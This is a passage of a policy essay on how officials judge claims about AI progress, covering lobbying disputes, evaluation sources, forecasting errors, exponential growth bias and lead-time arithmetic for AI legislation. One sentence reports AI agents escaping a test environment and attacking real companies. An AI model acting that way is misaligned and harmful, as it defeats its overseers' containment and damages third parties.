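The argument returned in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. When the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote on X that the company tried to design rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Sacks then objected that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He said developers would have to wait for approval of their models while China went ahead without such limits. Kahn (2026) sided mostly with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic's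 Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He conceded that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet than small ones do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He added that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's.

Critics who accuse Anthropic of "fear-mongering" are claiming that it exaggerates the danger, and tests by outsiders can settle part of that question. The charge of "regulatory capture" is about who benefits from the rules, so officials can check it by reading the rules and seeing what they cost. Anthropic and its critics could both be partly right, because a company can profit from a true warning.

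Sacks's case would be stronger if Anthropic had lobbied against exemptions for small firms, or if start-ups had closed or moved because of a rule it promoted. His post gave no example of either. The SB 53 exemption counts in Anthropic's favour, but its support for the law is fairly weak evidence about its motives, because publishing safety protocols takes little extra effort for a company that already does so. Its 2026 proposal for compulsory testing is a better way to judge the charge, because testing could delay a release, which would be expensive. An official could ask how long the tests would take and whether a company just above the threshold could afford them. Officials could also look at what other companies are asking for. AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, with millions coming from Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, according to Bloomberg's *The Web of Tech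 Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

In Britain, the main complaint is that companies have pushed government towards fast adoption and light rules. *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation (Dunn, 2026), described a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented AI as an answer to the government's problems. Ministers were enthusiastic, and the technology secretary later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector. Those at the meeting did not discuss what the savings would involve. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the prime minister on AI, had already said that the savings would require a "hard and painful" rebuilding of parts of the state.

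Dunn counted more than £476 million in government contracts for AI-related consultancy and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, had taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, had joined OpenAI. A separate investigation, Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, reported that the technology secretary had asked Google's boss to "sense check" AI policy. A government spokeswoman in the Lords said it was unfair and unfounded to suggest that ministers listen only to big technology companies.

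These facts show that companies had many opportunities to influence policy, but not that a particular decision changed as a result. Most of Dunn's interviewees were also anonymous. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* similarly reports that its researchers could not draw a causal link. Better evidence would be a draft rule that changed, after a company commented on it, in a way that no independent adviser had recommended.

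### Five questions to ask, in order

An official can test a claim about AI progress without deciding who is sincere.

1. What did the developer measure, who measured it, and on which tasks? Clark said in his speech that signs of situational awareness, meaning a model's apparent recognition of its own circumstances, had "jumped" in Anthropic's latest model. His source was the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its own tests. An official should ask for the tasks and scores behind the word "jumped". The same question would have been useful at the British cabinet meeting: which civil service tasks would AI take over, and who had timed them? If there is no measurement, as with the comparison to a creature, there is nothing further to check.

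2. What is the error range? A model that completes 5 of 10 tasks has a measured success rate of 50%, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. With 50 successes out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The official should also ask whether anyone repeated the test. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, described rejecting an experiment because it had no replicates, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from 28 November. She did not need to know that field to see the fault. She also said that AI research lacked a tradition of reproducing results.

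3. Has anyone independent measured the same thing? Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce, credited companies with an "earnest attempt" to assess their own models, but said that governments could not keep relying on firms "marking their own homework". His remarks are in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from 12 September. Independence depends on who chose the tasks, who ran them and who paid. Three reports that repeat the same company figure amount to one measurement.

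4. What result would prove the claim wrong, and by when? "I see no technical obstacle" is hard to refute. "The task length that leading models manage on METR's tests will double within 12 months" can fail. Sacks could face the same demand: how many start-ups would have to survive a testing law before he changed his mind? Some serious claims do not pass this step yet. McLean said that she could spell out how a single case of swine flu might become a pandemic, but that nobody had an equally specific account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, so there were no warning indicators to watch. The official should then record that the claim is untestable for now, which does not make it false.

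5. What does a qualified sceptic think? The right person knows the tests well and disputes what others infer from them, as Ramez Naam does with benchmarks and Witkin with METR's chart. Sceptics should declare their interests and answer the fourth question too. It helps to hear them last, because they can then criticise a particular measurement instead of AI in general.

### Independent sources

The International AI Safety Report is the best source on what researchers agree on. It began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where governments commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead a review of the science. Each country that attended could nominate an adviser, and McLean took the British seat. The second full edition came out in February 2026. Its contributors assess published research and don't run their own tests, so officials can use it to check whether a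 developer's claim fits the wider evidence, but not to confirm a new result. It also dates quickly. METR published its conflicting values for GPT-5.6 Sol four months after the February edition.

METR is more useful for checking claims about how fast models are improving, because it gives models from different companies the same tasks. An official can use its results to see whether one company's model is above or below the general trend. The results are weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, and METR needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release.

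Epoch AI's estimates of training compute let an official check a developer's statements about scale without asking the developer. The estimates rely heavily on public information, so they are less certain when companies disclose little. Epoch AI also publishes benchmarks. OpenAI paid for one of them, a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, so an official should check who funded each test.

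The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, can test some models before their release. It can also draw on security agencies for knowledge of cyber and biological attacks that outside researchers don't have. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, tracks how abilities have changed across the successive models it has tested. This makes the institute the strongest of the four sources on security risks, though it is less useful on office work. Companies give it access largely by agreement, and outsiders cannot repeat tests whose details it keeps secret. It is also part of a government that wants AI to bring economic growth.

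Agreement among all four is weaker evidence than it seems because the International AI Safety Report cites METR and the institute. An error in a METR measurement could be repeated in the report and appear to be independently confirmed.

### Two failed predictions

*AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The measurement was reasonable for its period but failed as an extrapolation. Amodei and Hernandez had acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend.

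In a 2022 paper also called *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser explained that the pace could not last because of cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making huge numbers of them work together. The cost argument is easy to reproduce. A doubling every 3.4 months means 11.5 times as much compute each year. If the price of compute halves every two years, spending has to rise about 8.2-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million in 2018 would be followed by one costing about $360 billion in 2023 and one costing $24 trillion in 2025, close to the annual output of the US economy. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI told the Lords committee in September 2023 that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million.

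The early growth was so fast partly because the first runs were cheap. A laboratory can go from spending thousands of dollars to spending millions within a few years, but it can't multiply its budget like that indefinitely. Since 2020, compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year on Epoch AI's estimate, a doubling every 5.2 months. The two rates look similar, but the gap between them widens quickly:

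| Years of growth | Doubling every 3.4 months | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 times | 5 times |
| 3 | 1,500 times | 125 times |
| 5 | 205,000 times | 3,100 times |

An official who assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2018 rate would have overestimated it by a factor of 66 after five years, while one who took Lohn and Musser's paper to mean that growth was nearly over would have missed a 3,100-fold increase. The paper's narrower conclusion, that progress could not depend on extra compute alone, has held up better, since many recent gains came from new training methods. When someone extends a trend, officials should ask where the money to sustain it would come from and when it would run out.

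Forecasters have made the opposite mistake with benchmarks, underestimating how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In its 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

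That record is a good reason to distrust an adviser who predicts, without giving a specific cause, that benchmark scores will soon level off. It is much weaker evidence about AI's effect on the economy, because an expert who underestimated how well AI would do in a mathematics contest may still be right that companies will adopt it slowly. Officials should therefore ask for a forecaster's record on the kind of question they need answered.

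### How the Lords handled conflicting testimony

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models in July 2023. It heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, with help from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. It limited the inquiry to the next three years, which made the disagreements easier to compare.

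At the first hearing, a member asked four witnesses what was hype and what was real. Hogarth thought AI was underhyped. He said the compute available to a model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade and might grow by a factor of up to a million in the next. Those figures imply that compute doubled every four and a half months over the past decade and would double every six months, at the fastest, over the next, so he was already allowing for a slowdown. Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2020 is somewhat faster than the upper end of his forecast.

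Brooks thought the focus on ever larger models missed an equally important change. Small firms could now adapt open models, which anyone can download, without spending millions of pounds. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had worked at Amazon, warned that big companies wanted to keep their systems closed and that regulatory capture was a serious danger. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, worried most about time. Britain had taken 12 years to legislate after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, and she did not think it had that long to legislate on AI.

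Several witnesses had something at stake. Brooks's company, Stability AI, released open models and stood to gain from the policy he recommended. Hogarth had invested in AI companies. He told the committee that he had gone through every investment with the department's most senior civil servant and was selling those that conflicted with his role. The chair, Baroness Stowell, asked for the details to be made public. At the last hearing, McLean suggested that regulators exchange staff with the companies they regulate. Stowell pointed out the risk of capture. McLean agreed, but thought regulators needed the expertise so badly that they should manage the risk.

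In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged that large leaps in capability were possible within three years and that more capable open models were highly likely to spread. It considered a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage, unlikely in that time but said it could not be ruled out. The committee also called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk models, because relying on voluntary promises from a few firms would be "naïve".

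That forecast could be checked because it defined a catastrophe and set a time period. The committee's treatment of existential risk, meaning a threat to human life worldwide, was weaker. It called concerns about this risk exaggerated, although McLean had testified that nobody could yet describe the path to the more catastrophic outcomes well enough to measure progress towards them. The evidence gave more support to the conclusion that this progress could not yet be measured than to the claim that the concerns were exaggerated.

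Readers can use the committee's footnotes to trace many of its judgments to particular witnesses and spot those with an interest in the outcome. For example, the committee saw strong arguments for an approach that supported responsible innovation, but four of the six submissions it cited for this came from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The conclusion may still be right, but an official relying on it should look for support from people with less to gain.

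The committee also asked the government to use better governance and transparency to protect its technology department and the new AI institute from capture. The government replied in May 2024. Computer Weekly reported that Stowell thought the government had done too little to guard key public bodies. She was still writing to the department's top civil servant that October.

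## Why officials put the issue off

James Phillips, a neuroscientist, joined the staff of 10 Downing Street in April 2020 and advised the prime minister on science and technology until 2022. His team often talked to researchers at the leading AI companies. In his 2023 Spectator article, *Mind games*, he wrote that these researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public, and that some were frightened because their systems did things they could not understand or predict. His team grew more and more concerned.

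Phillips names no researcher and gives no dates, so it is unclear from his account how early the warnings came. He wrote that worry about the speed of progress prompted the government's AI taskforce, which ministers announced in March 2023. The response took about three years if the conversations began soon after he arrived in Downing Street, or about one year if they came near the end of his time there.

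In December 2022, a written warning followed from the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government. *AI Council*, a Cambridge research group's list of the committee's publications, names the science minister as the recipient. In a surviving draft, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), the council saw "an accelerating trend" in what language models could do. It thought new threats might appear in two to five years, including models that search software for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. That forecast has held up well, since Claude Mythos Preview prompted this concern in 2026. But most of the memo was about Britain falling behind American and Chinese companies. The council wanted the country to build its own capability in language models, and asked the government to study the options, spell out the risks of doing nothing and write a plan.

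Within four months the government had announced the taskforce, £900 million for computing power and a white paper on AI regulation. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) listed and welcomed these steps. Some of the work was probably under way before the memo arrived, so the order of events doesn't prove that the council caused it.

Other accounts contradict the idea that the government had ignored AI until then. Gill and Shepley (2023) wrote in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* that the government had been "alive to" the technology for some time and had issued guidance on its use in the public sector, although they wanted it to prepare much harder for AI's domestic effects. In June 2023 Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had led work on the council's second briefing, wrote to the technology secretary about measures in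 progress, such as the Online Safety Bill. He warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gill, Shepley and Lawrence describe work on using AI and on the harms of existing systems, whereas Phillips was worried about what the trend would produce next. A government could be busy with that work and still neglect his concern. It is unclear whether a minister considered the concern of Phillips's team and rejected it, or whether nobody with the power to act ever had to decide. The advice ministers received between 2020 and 2022 would help show which happened.

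### Misjudging exponential growth

People put off a fast-growing problem partly because they expect it to grow more slowly than it does, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of figures that grew about 2.7-fold a year and asked them to predict the value for the tenth year. At the same growth rate, the series would have reached about 22,000, but nine in ten people predicted less than half of that.

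Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the earlier results in a formula. If a quantity grows by a factor g in each period, people continue the series as though the factor were

α × g^β

In the experiments, α was 1 or slightly more, and β was usually below 0.2. Suppose a quantity doubles every period. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, people expect it to grow by about 15% each period (a factor of 2^0.2). After five periods it is 32 times its original size, but they expect it to have only doubled.

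A prediction below the formula's answer is not always a mistake, since few real things keep doubling for long and the person may expect growth to slow. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, avoided this problem in their first study by asking about the past. In March 2020, they asked Americans recruited online to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

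In the second study, half the participants first read a short reminder that cases doubled every three days and that many people wrongly assume linear growth. Their estimates followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the other half did. In the third study, everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the total 15 days later. Half of them first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were about 2.7 times as high as the other half's, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Chance alone would rarely produce these differences in support (p = 0.019 and 0.024), but p-values don't show how large an effect is.

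Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the participants, who were members of the public, were unusually ready to learn because the disease filled the news. An AI trend is more remote from most people's lives. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, notes that people with advanced training in mathematics also show the bias. *Is my visualization better than yours?* adds that both government officials and the public misjudged the growth of the pandemic, though a government may play down an outbreak for other reasons.

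A briefer can still use the third study's method, which is free. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Before showing a projection, the briefer could ask a minister to write down what that figure would be after four, eight and twelve months if it doubled every four months. The answers are 24, 48 and 96 hours, and most people would remember working them out.

Exponential growth bias probably makes a trend seem less urgent to officials who are new to it, but it is a poor explanation for delay among people who already accept the trend, as Phillips's colleagues did.

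### Scarce attention

Phillips had come to Downing Street to improve how Britain funds science, but the pandemic took up much of his first year, he recalled in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. The prime minister's Policy Unit usually had six or seven leads, each covering a field such as health or defence, and he thought he was the first to cover science and technology. He had to split his time between AI, coronavirus tests and setting up a new research agency.

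Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner set out a general theory of why governments put issues off in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Governments receive far more information than they can use. Their departments can work on many subjects at once, but the people at the top can take up only a few. Most subjects therefore stay with specialists who can make small adjustments but lack the power to change course. Problems build up until something forces leaders to take up the subject, and the government may then try to make up for years of neglect with one large change. If the theory is right, most policy changes should be tiny and a few should be huge, with not many in between. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in decades of US federal budgets.

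Members of the US Congress introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before. Hayward noted in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (2023) that British ministers also began to sound more wary that spring.

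The number of bills measures attention rather than action. Only 14 of the 191 state bills, or about 7%, became law in 2023. A single jump in the number of bills could also have other explanations, such as a sudden change in the technology itself. But if the theory is right that the main obstacle is a lack of attention at the top, people who brief officials will achieve little by repeating a warning to a specialist who already agrees. They would do better to have a modest proposal ready for when a minister has time for it.

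### Harm that is not yet visible

Officials face less pressure to act on a trend in AI capabilities than on a visible harm, because a trend has no victims to complain to newspapers and elected representatives. A politician who acts on the trend must immediately spend money and time and argue with companies. If the measure works, the harm never occurs, so voters have little reason to be grateful.

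British polling shows that ministers were under little pressure from voters. The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) cites research by the polling company Focaldata on "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. Only 12% of voters said the issue felt urgent. Focaldata expected that number to rise dramatically if there were a major cyberattack.

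Legislators also tend to write laws about harms they have already seen. In February 2023, company representatives, scientists, investors and officials met at Ditchley Park. The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction* (2023) summarises their discussion and calls governments "utterly unprepared" for the possible speed of change. It says the laws then in preparation dealt with data use and privacy on the existing internet. Many participants had money or careers in generative AI, which gave them reason to expect it to bring great change, but their description of the pending laws does not depend on that expectation.

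The best survey evidence comes from Hatz and colleagues, who surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View among local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same view, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Same view, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
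| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Researchers had been publishing scaling laws for two years before the first survey. Officials' overall opinions then moved by 15 to 20 percentage points in a single year, after the release of a product that anyone could try. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, and the year between the surveys also brought GPT-4, image generators and extensive news coverage. But all of these made AI more visible, so they support the same explanation. The survey can't show whether better data on the trend would have had a similar effect, because nobody gave the officials such data.

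### Nobody's job

Of the local officials surveyed, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 30% thought it likely. 52% said they did not have enough information to make such decisions now, and 30% said they did. Since majorities favoured regulation in both years, some officials must have wanted rules while expecting to have no part in making them. That expectation is often reasonable for a county councillor, because a county has no control over how a company trains a model. It does more damage in a national government, where every department can reasonably believe that AI is another department's responsibility.

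Phillips's story about coronavirus tests shows what happens when nobody is responsible for making an argument. In the spring of 2020, British rules required every test to be at least as accurate as the PCR laboratory method, which officials assumed would catch 99% of infections. In April his team realised that speed and scale mattered just as much as accuracy. If 1,000 people are infected, a test that catches 99% of cases but reaches only 100 of those people finds 99 infections, while a test that catches half the cases but reaches everyone finds 500.

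The arithmetic is simple, yet Phillips's team spent about three months writing notes without finding anyone who could change the policy. According to Phillips, the officials in charge lacked the scientific training to judge the argument, so they judged the people making it, and trusted major international health bodies over some newcomers in Downing Street. The policy changed in July, after the prime minister's chief adviser asked Phillips for a paper and called the senior scientists to a meeting, where they agreed that Phillips was right. Phillips won this dispute, and the officials who disagreed might describe it differently. His explanation is still plausible, because people who can't assess an argument have little to go on except the reputation of those making it.

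A minister responded similarly to a warning about AI. In March 2023 an MP asked the government to respond to an open letter that called for a pause in "giant AI experiments". Scully (2023) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, that industry should take part in the debate, and then pointed out that people had raised doubts about some of the signatures. The doubts were a fair reason to be careful with the list of names, but they had no bearing on whether large models were becoming dangerous.

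An issue can also lose its owner when a government reorganises. The terms of the AI Council's members ended in 2023, within a year of its memo. The technology department set up a wider group of advisers to cover all its priorities, according to a UK government news story, and left safety research to the new taskforce. That gave safety a clearer owner than before, but the experts who had asked for a national plan could no longer follow up on it as a group.

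Splitting responsibility for an issue between two bodies can be as bad as giving it to no one. The Spectator reported that the British government recommended that doctors use AI to transcribe consultations, but NHS England, which runs the health service, told GPs not to because the tools hadn't been tested enough. Rivalry between committees causes similar problems in the US Congress.

### Goals that compete with AI policy

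A minister who accepts that AI is improving quickly, and has the time and clear responsibility to act, may still put other goals first. The Spectator described such a case in February 2026. Data centres need grid connections, which were scarce in Britain. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, had to meet a clean-power target by 2030 and did not want to move a data centre ahead of an onshore wind farm in the queue. An unnamed official said that at meetings of the government's AI Energy Council, he always said the request was impossible. He and Lisa Nandy, another cabinet minister, had reportedly complained in July 2025 that a cabinet away-day included a session on AI.

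Other ministers also had strong arguments. British industry paid four times as much for energy as American industry, and the country was on course to miss its target for data-centre capacity. But a fight with Miliband would have angered Labour MPs at a time when some of them were threatening to remove the prime minister, Keir Starmer.

The magazine is hostile to Miliband's climate policy, and most of its sources on the dispute are anonymous. The dispute was also about building AI infrastructure, so it provides little direct evidence about safety rules. But it shows how one department's reasonable refusal can hold up another's plan, even if no one in the cabinet has decided that AI is unimportant.

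Starmer's ministers published an action plan for AI and economic growth in January 2025, and a year later an audit found that they had delivered 75% of the plan's proposals. In July 2024 they had also promised a law on the most powerful models, but by March 2026 they had produced neither a bill nor a consultation, as *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, complained. Ministers could move quickly on AI when it served economic growth, their main goal, so neither ignorance nor a slow civil service fully explains the delay to the law, though a bill is harder to deliver than most items in an action plan.

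### The case for waiting

Some officials put off decisions about AI for good reasons. Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, told a committee that he saw advantages in principle in a national language model, but that the government would have to wait before deciding whether to build one or use other people's, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He said "action based on evidence" would be a theme of his answers. The AI Council had wanted quick progress on this. By 2026 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that strongly supports AI, was advising Britain not to try to compete in training frontier models. If the institute is right, Camrose's caution saved a lot of money.

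Early rules carry a similar risk. Suppose a legislature had regulated models in 2022 only by the amount of compute used to train them. The law would have missed much of the later progress from reinforcement learning. Companies would have spent money on complying, voters would have believed that someone was in control, and the legislature would have been reluctant to pass a second law.

Waiting can be the better choice when research will soon show which rule is right. Suppose a government must choose between two rules that are equally likely to be right, and the wrong one would do 10 units of damage. Choosing now has an expected damage of 5 units. If a year of research would reveal the right rule, waiting is better as long as a year without any rule does less than 5 units of damage. Research on AI does produce answers at this pace. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice in the 2020 scaling-law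 paper after only two years.

Predictions of rapid growth have also failed. For example, the trend in training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018 did not hold. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, argues that prominent forecasters have long treated exponential growth as a natural property of technology and its continuation as certain. This is a valid objection to presenting a doubling time as a law of nature, but it doesn't show that a particular measured trend is about to end.

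In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make a more specific objection. They fit an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data and find that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. They also prove that a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates leads to a slowdown in the near future. An exponential and the early part of an S-curve look almost the same, so the data available at the time could support both readings. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and did not claim to offer a reliable forecast of their own. Their point about fragility still holds, but METR's update in November 2026 weakened the claim that growth was already slowing, because it found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

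Forecasters have also often underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a 2021 contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked superforecasters to predict progress on two difficult benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Their predictions were far too low. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts did even worse. Failed forecasts are therefore a good reason to prepare for several speeds of progress rather than assume it will be slow.

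### Collingridge's dilemma and the cost of lead time

David Collingridge described the problem behind this argument, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and workers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma does not show whether governments should generally act early or late, since both have drawbacks.

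Collingridge himself advised policymakers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, thin evidence is a reason not to build a national model or fix a technical standard in law for ten years. It is a much weaker reason not to pay for tests or require companies to report their results, because a government can drop either within a year or two. Camrose's reasoning was sound for an expensive purchase, but officials can easily misapply it to cheap, reversible measures.

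The simple calculation in favour of waiting also leaves out lead time, the time between a government's decision to act and the measure taking effect. A government that waits for clear evidence of harm has no protection while it waits, or while it then drafts the law, passes it and hires people to enforce it. The harm that convinced ministers can continue throughout the lead time, so waiting for evidence carries little risk if the lead time is a month but much more if it is two years.

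For a trend with a steady doubling time, the growth during the lead time is

growth = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lead time. The two doubling times below are close to METR's estimates of how quickly the time horizon has been doubling since 2023 and since 2019.

| Lead time | Growth if the time horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
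|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

A slow legislature needs a better estimate of the trend than a fast one does. The choice between the two doubling times makes little difference over a lead time of six months, but over 24 months the two projections differ by a factor of six.

The same formula can give a deadline. Suppose a government wants compulsory testing in force before models can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Getting from 12 hours to 160 takes 3.7 doublings, which is 15 months at the faster rate and 26 months at the slower one. If the law takes 24 months, the government had two months from February 2026 to decide at the slower rate, and at the faster rate it should have decided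 nine months before that date. METR's confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the faster rate, those bounds give 20 months and 5 months, so a 24-month law would arrive too late anywhere in the interval.

None of these figures measures harm. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year, because the length of the test tasks they can complete doubles every seven months. It extends the trend to a system about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though it adds that nobody knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. But the trend only measures task length, and completing tasks three times as long does not make a system three times as capable.

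Harm may also grow very differently from task length. If breaking into a certain kind of computer system takes a skilled person ten hours, a rise in the time horizon from 5 to 20 hours could make such attacks common, while a rise from 20 to 80 hours would add little, even though both are fourfold increases. A longer horizon on software tasks may not matter at all for a biological weapon if the difficult part is laboratory work. Access to models and the quality of defences matter too. The table shows how far conditions may change before a measure takes effect, but officials need separate evidence to judge whether the change is dangerous.

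Britain's promised AI law is an example of delay. The government announced it in July 2024 and expected to have a draft by the end of that year. The next legislative programme, in May 2026, contained no AI bill (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in early October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to cover. Later that month, the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

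Twenty-seven months had passed between the promise and the clause, and Parliament still had to pass the bill. Over such a period, the time horizon would grow about 108-fold at the faster rate and about 14-fold at the slower one. Ministers learned a good deal while they waited. That summer, AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked real companies, an episode that Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes along with similar reports from other developers. But the government could have asked for a power to inspect and test in 2024, because the power would have been useful without knowledge of those attacks, and the government needed information more when it knew less.

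## What moved governments from hearing warnings to taking decisions

Governments sometimes decide to act even though the reasons for delay usually remain. The best-known account of how this happens comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy, asking which subjects had their attention and why. He published the results in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

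Kingdon concluded that a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time, when three things that develop largely independently coincide. Officials must see a condition as a problem that government ought to deal with. Someone must have a workable proposal, which specialists have often been refining for years before anyone in power wants it. The political moment must also be right, perhaps because of an election, a new minister or a change in the public mood.

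Some policy windows open on schedule, as when a new president takes office. Others follow a focusing event, a sudden, visible event such as an air crash that puts an issue at the top of the political agenda. Kingdon thought that these events seldom do this alone and mostly strengthen a worry that officials already had.

Something is always changing in politics, so anyone looking back at a decision can find a recent change that seems to explain it. Analysts can guard against this by asking what officials knew beforehand, what changed shortly before they decided, and what exactly they decided. If a long-run trend moved officials, they should not have needed a recent event to act, whereas a response to a demonstration of a new ability should have come soon afterwards and dealt with that ability in particular.

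### The US chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for AI and supercomputers, and of equipment for making advanced chips. Alan Estevez, the official responsible, summarised the rule three weeks later at the Washington think tank CNAS, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The rule also covered top-end chips made abroad with American technology or software, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could no longer make such chips to a Chinese company's design and ship them to China. Americans could no longer help run China's most advanced production lines, though China could still make older chips for products such as washing machines and car airbags.

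OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly eight weeks later, so American officials had adopted one of the decade's most consequential AI policies before most people had used a language model.

Ben Buchanan, who joined the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI, explained the reasoning in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. The strongest technical signal for him was the 2020 scaling-law paper, which gave mathematical support to an intuition few people had. GPT-3 followed in May and added to his evidence that heavy investment in computing power produced more capable models. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He admitted that he could not prove any of this when he arrived at the White House.

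He belonged to a group that already had proposals for export controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. A commission on AI and national security, set up by Congress, recommended export controls in a 750-page report in 2021. Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had written reports on the same subject at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By 2021 all three worked for Biden, as did a researcher from the commission. Biden's staff could also use an existing legal power instead of asking Congress for a new one, because in 2020 the first Trump administration had stretched American export law to cover foreign-made goods in order to restrict the Chinese company Huawei.

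Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. His officials then spent months trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, to adopt similar rules. The administration went ahead alone in October, partly because Nvidia's most powerful chip, the H100, was about to enter full production. Officials wanted the rule in force before Chinese companies could buy it.

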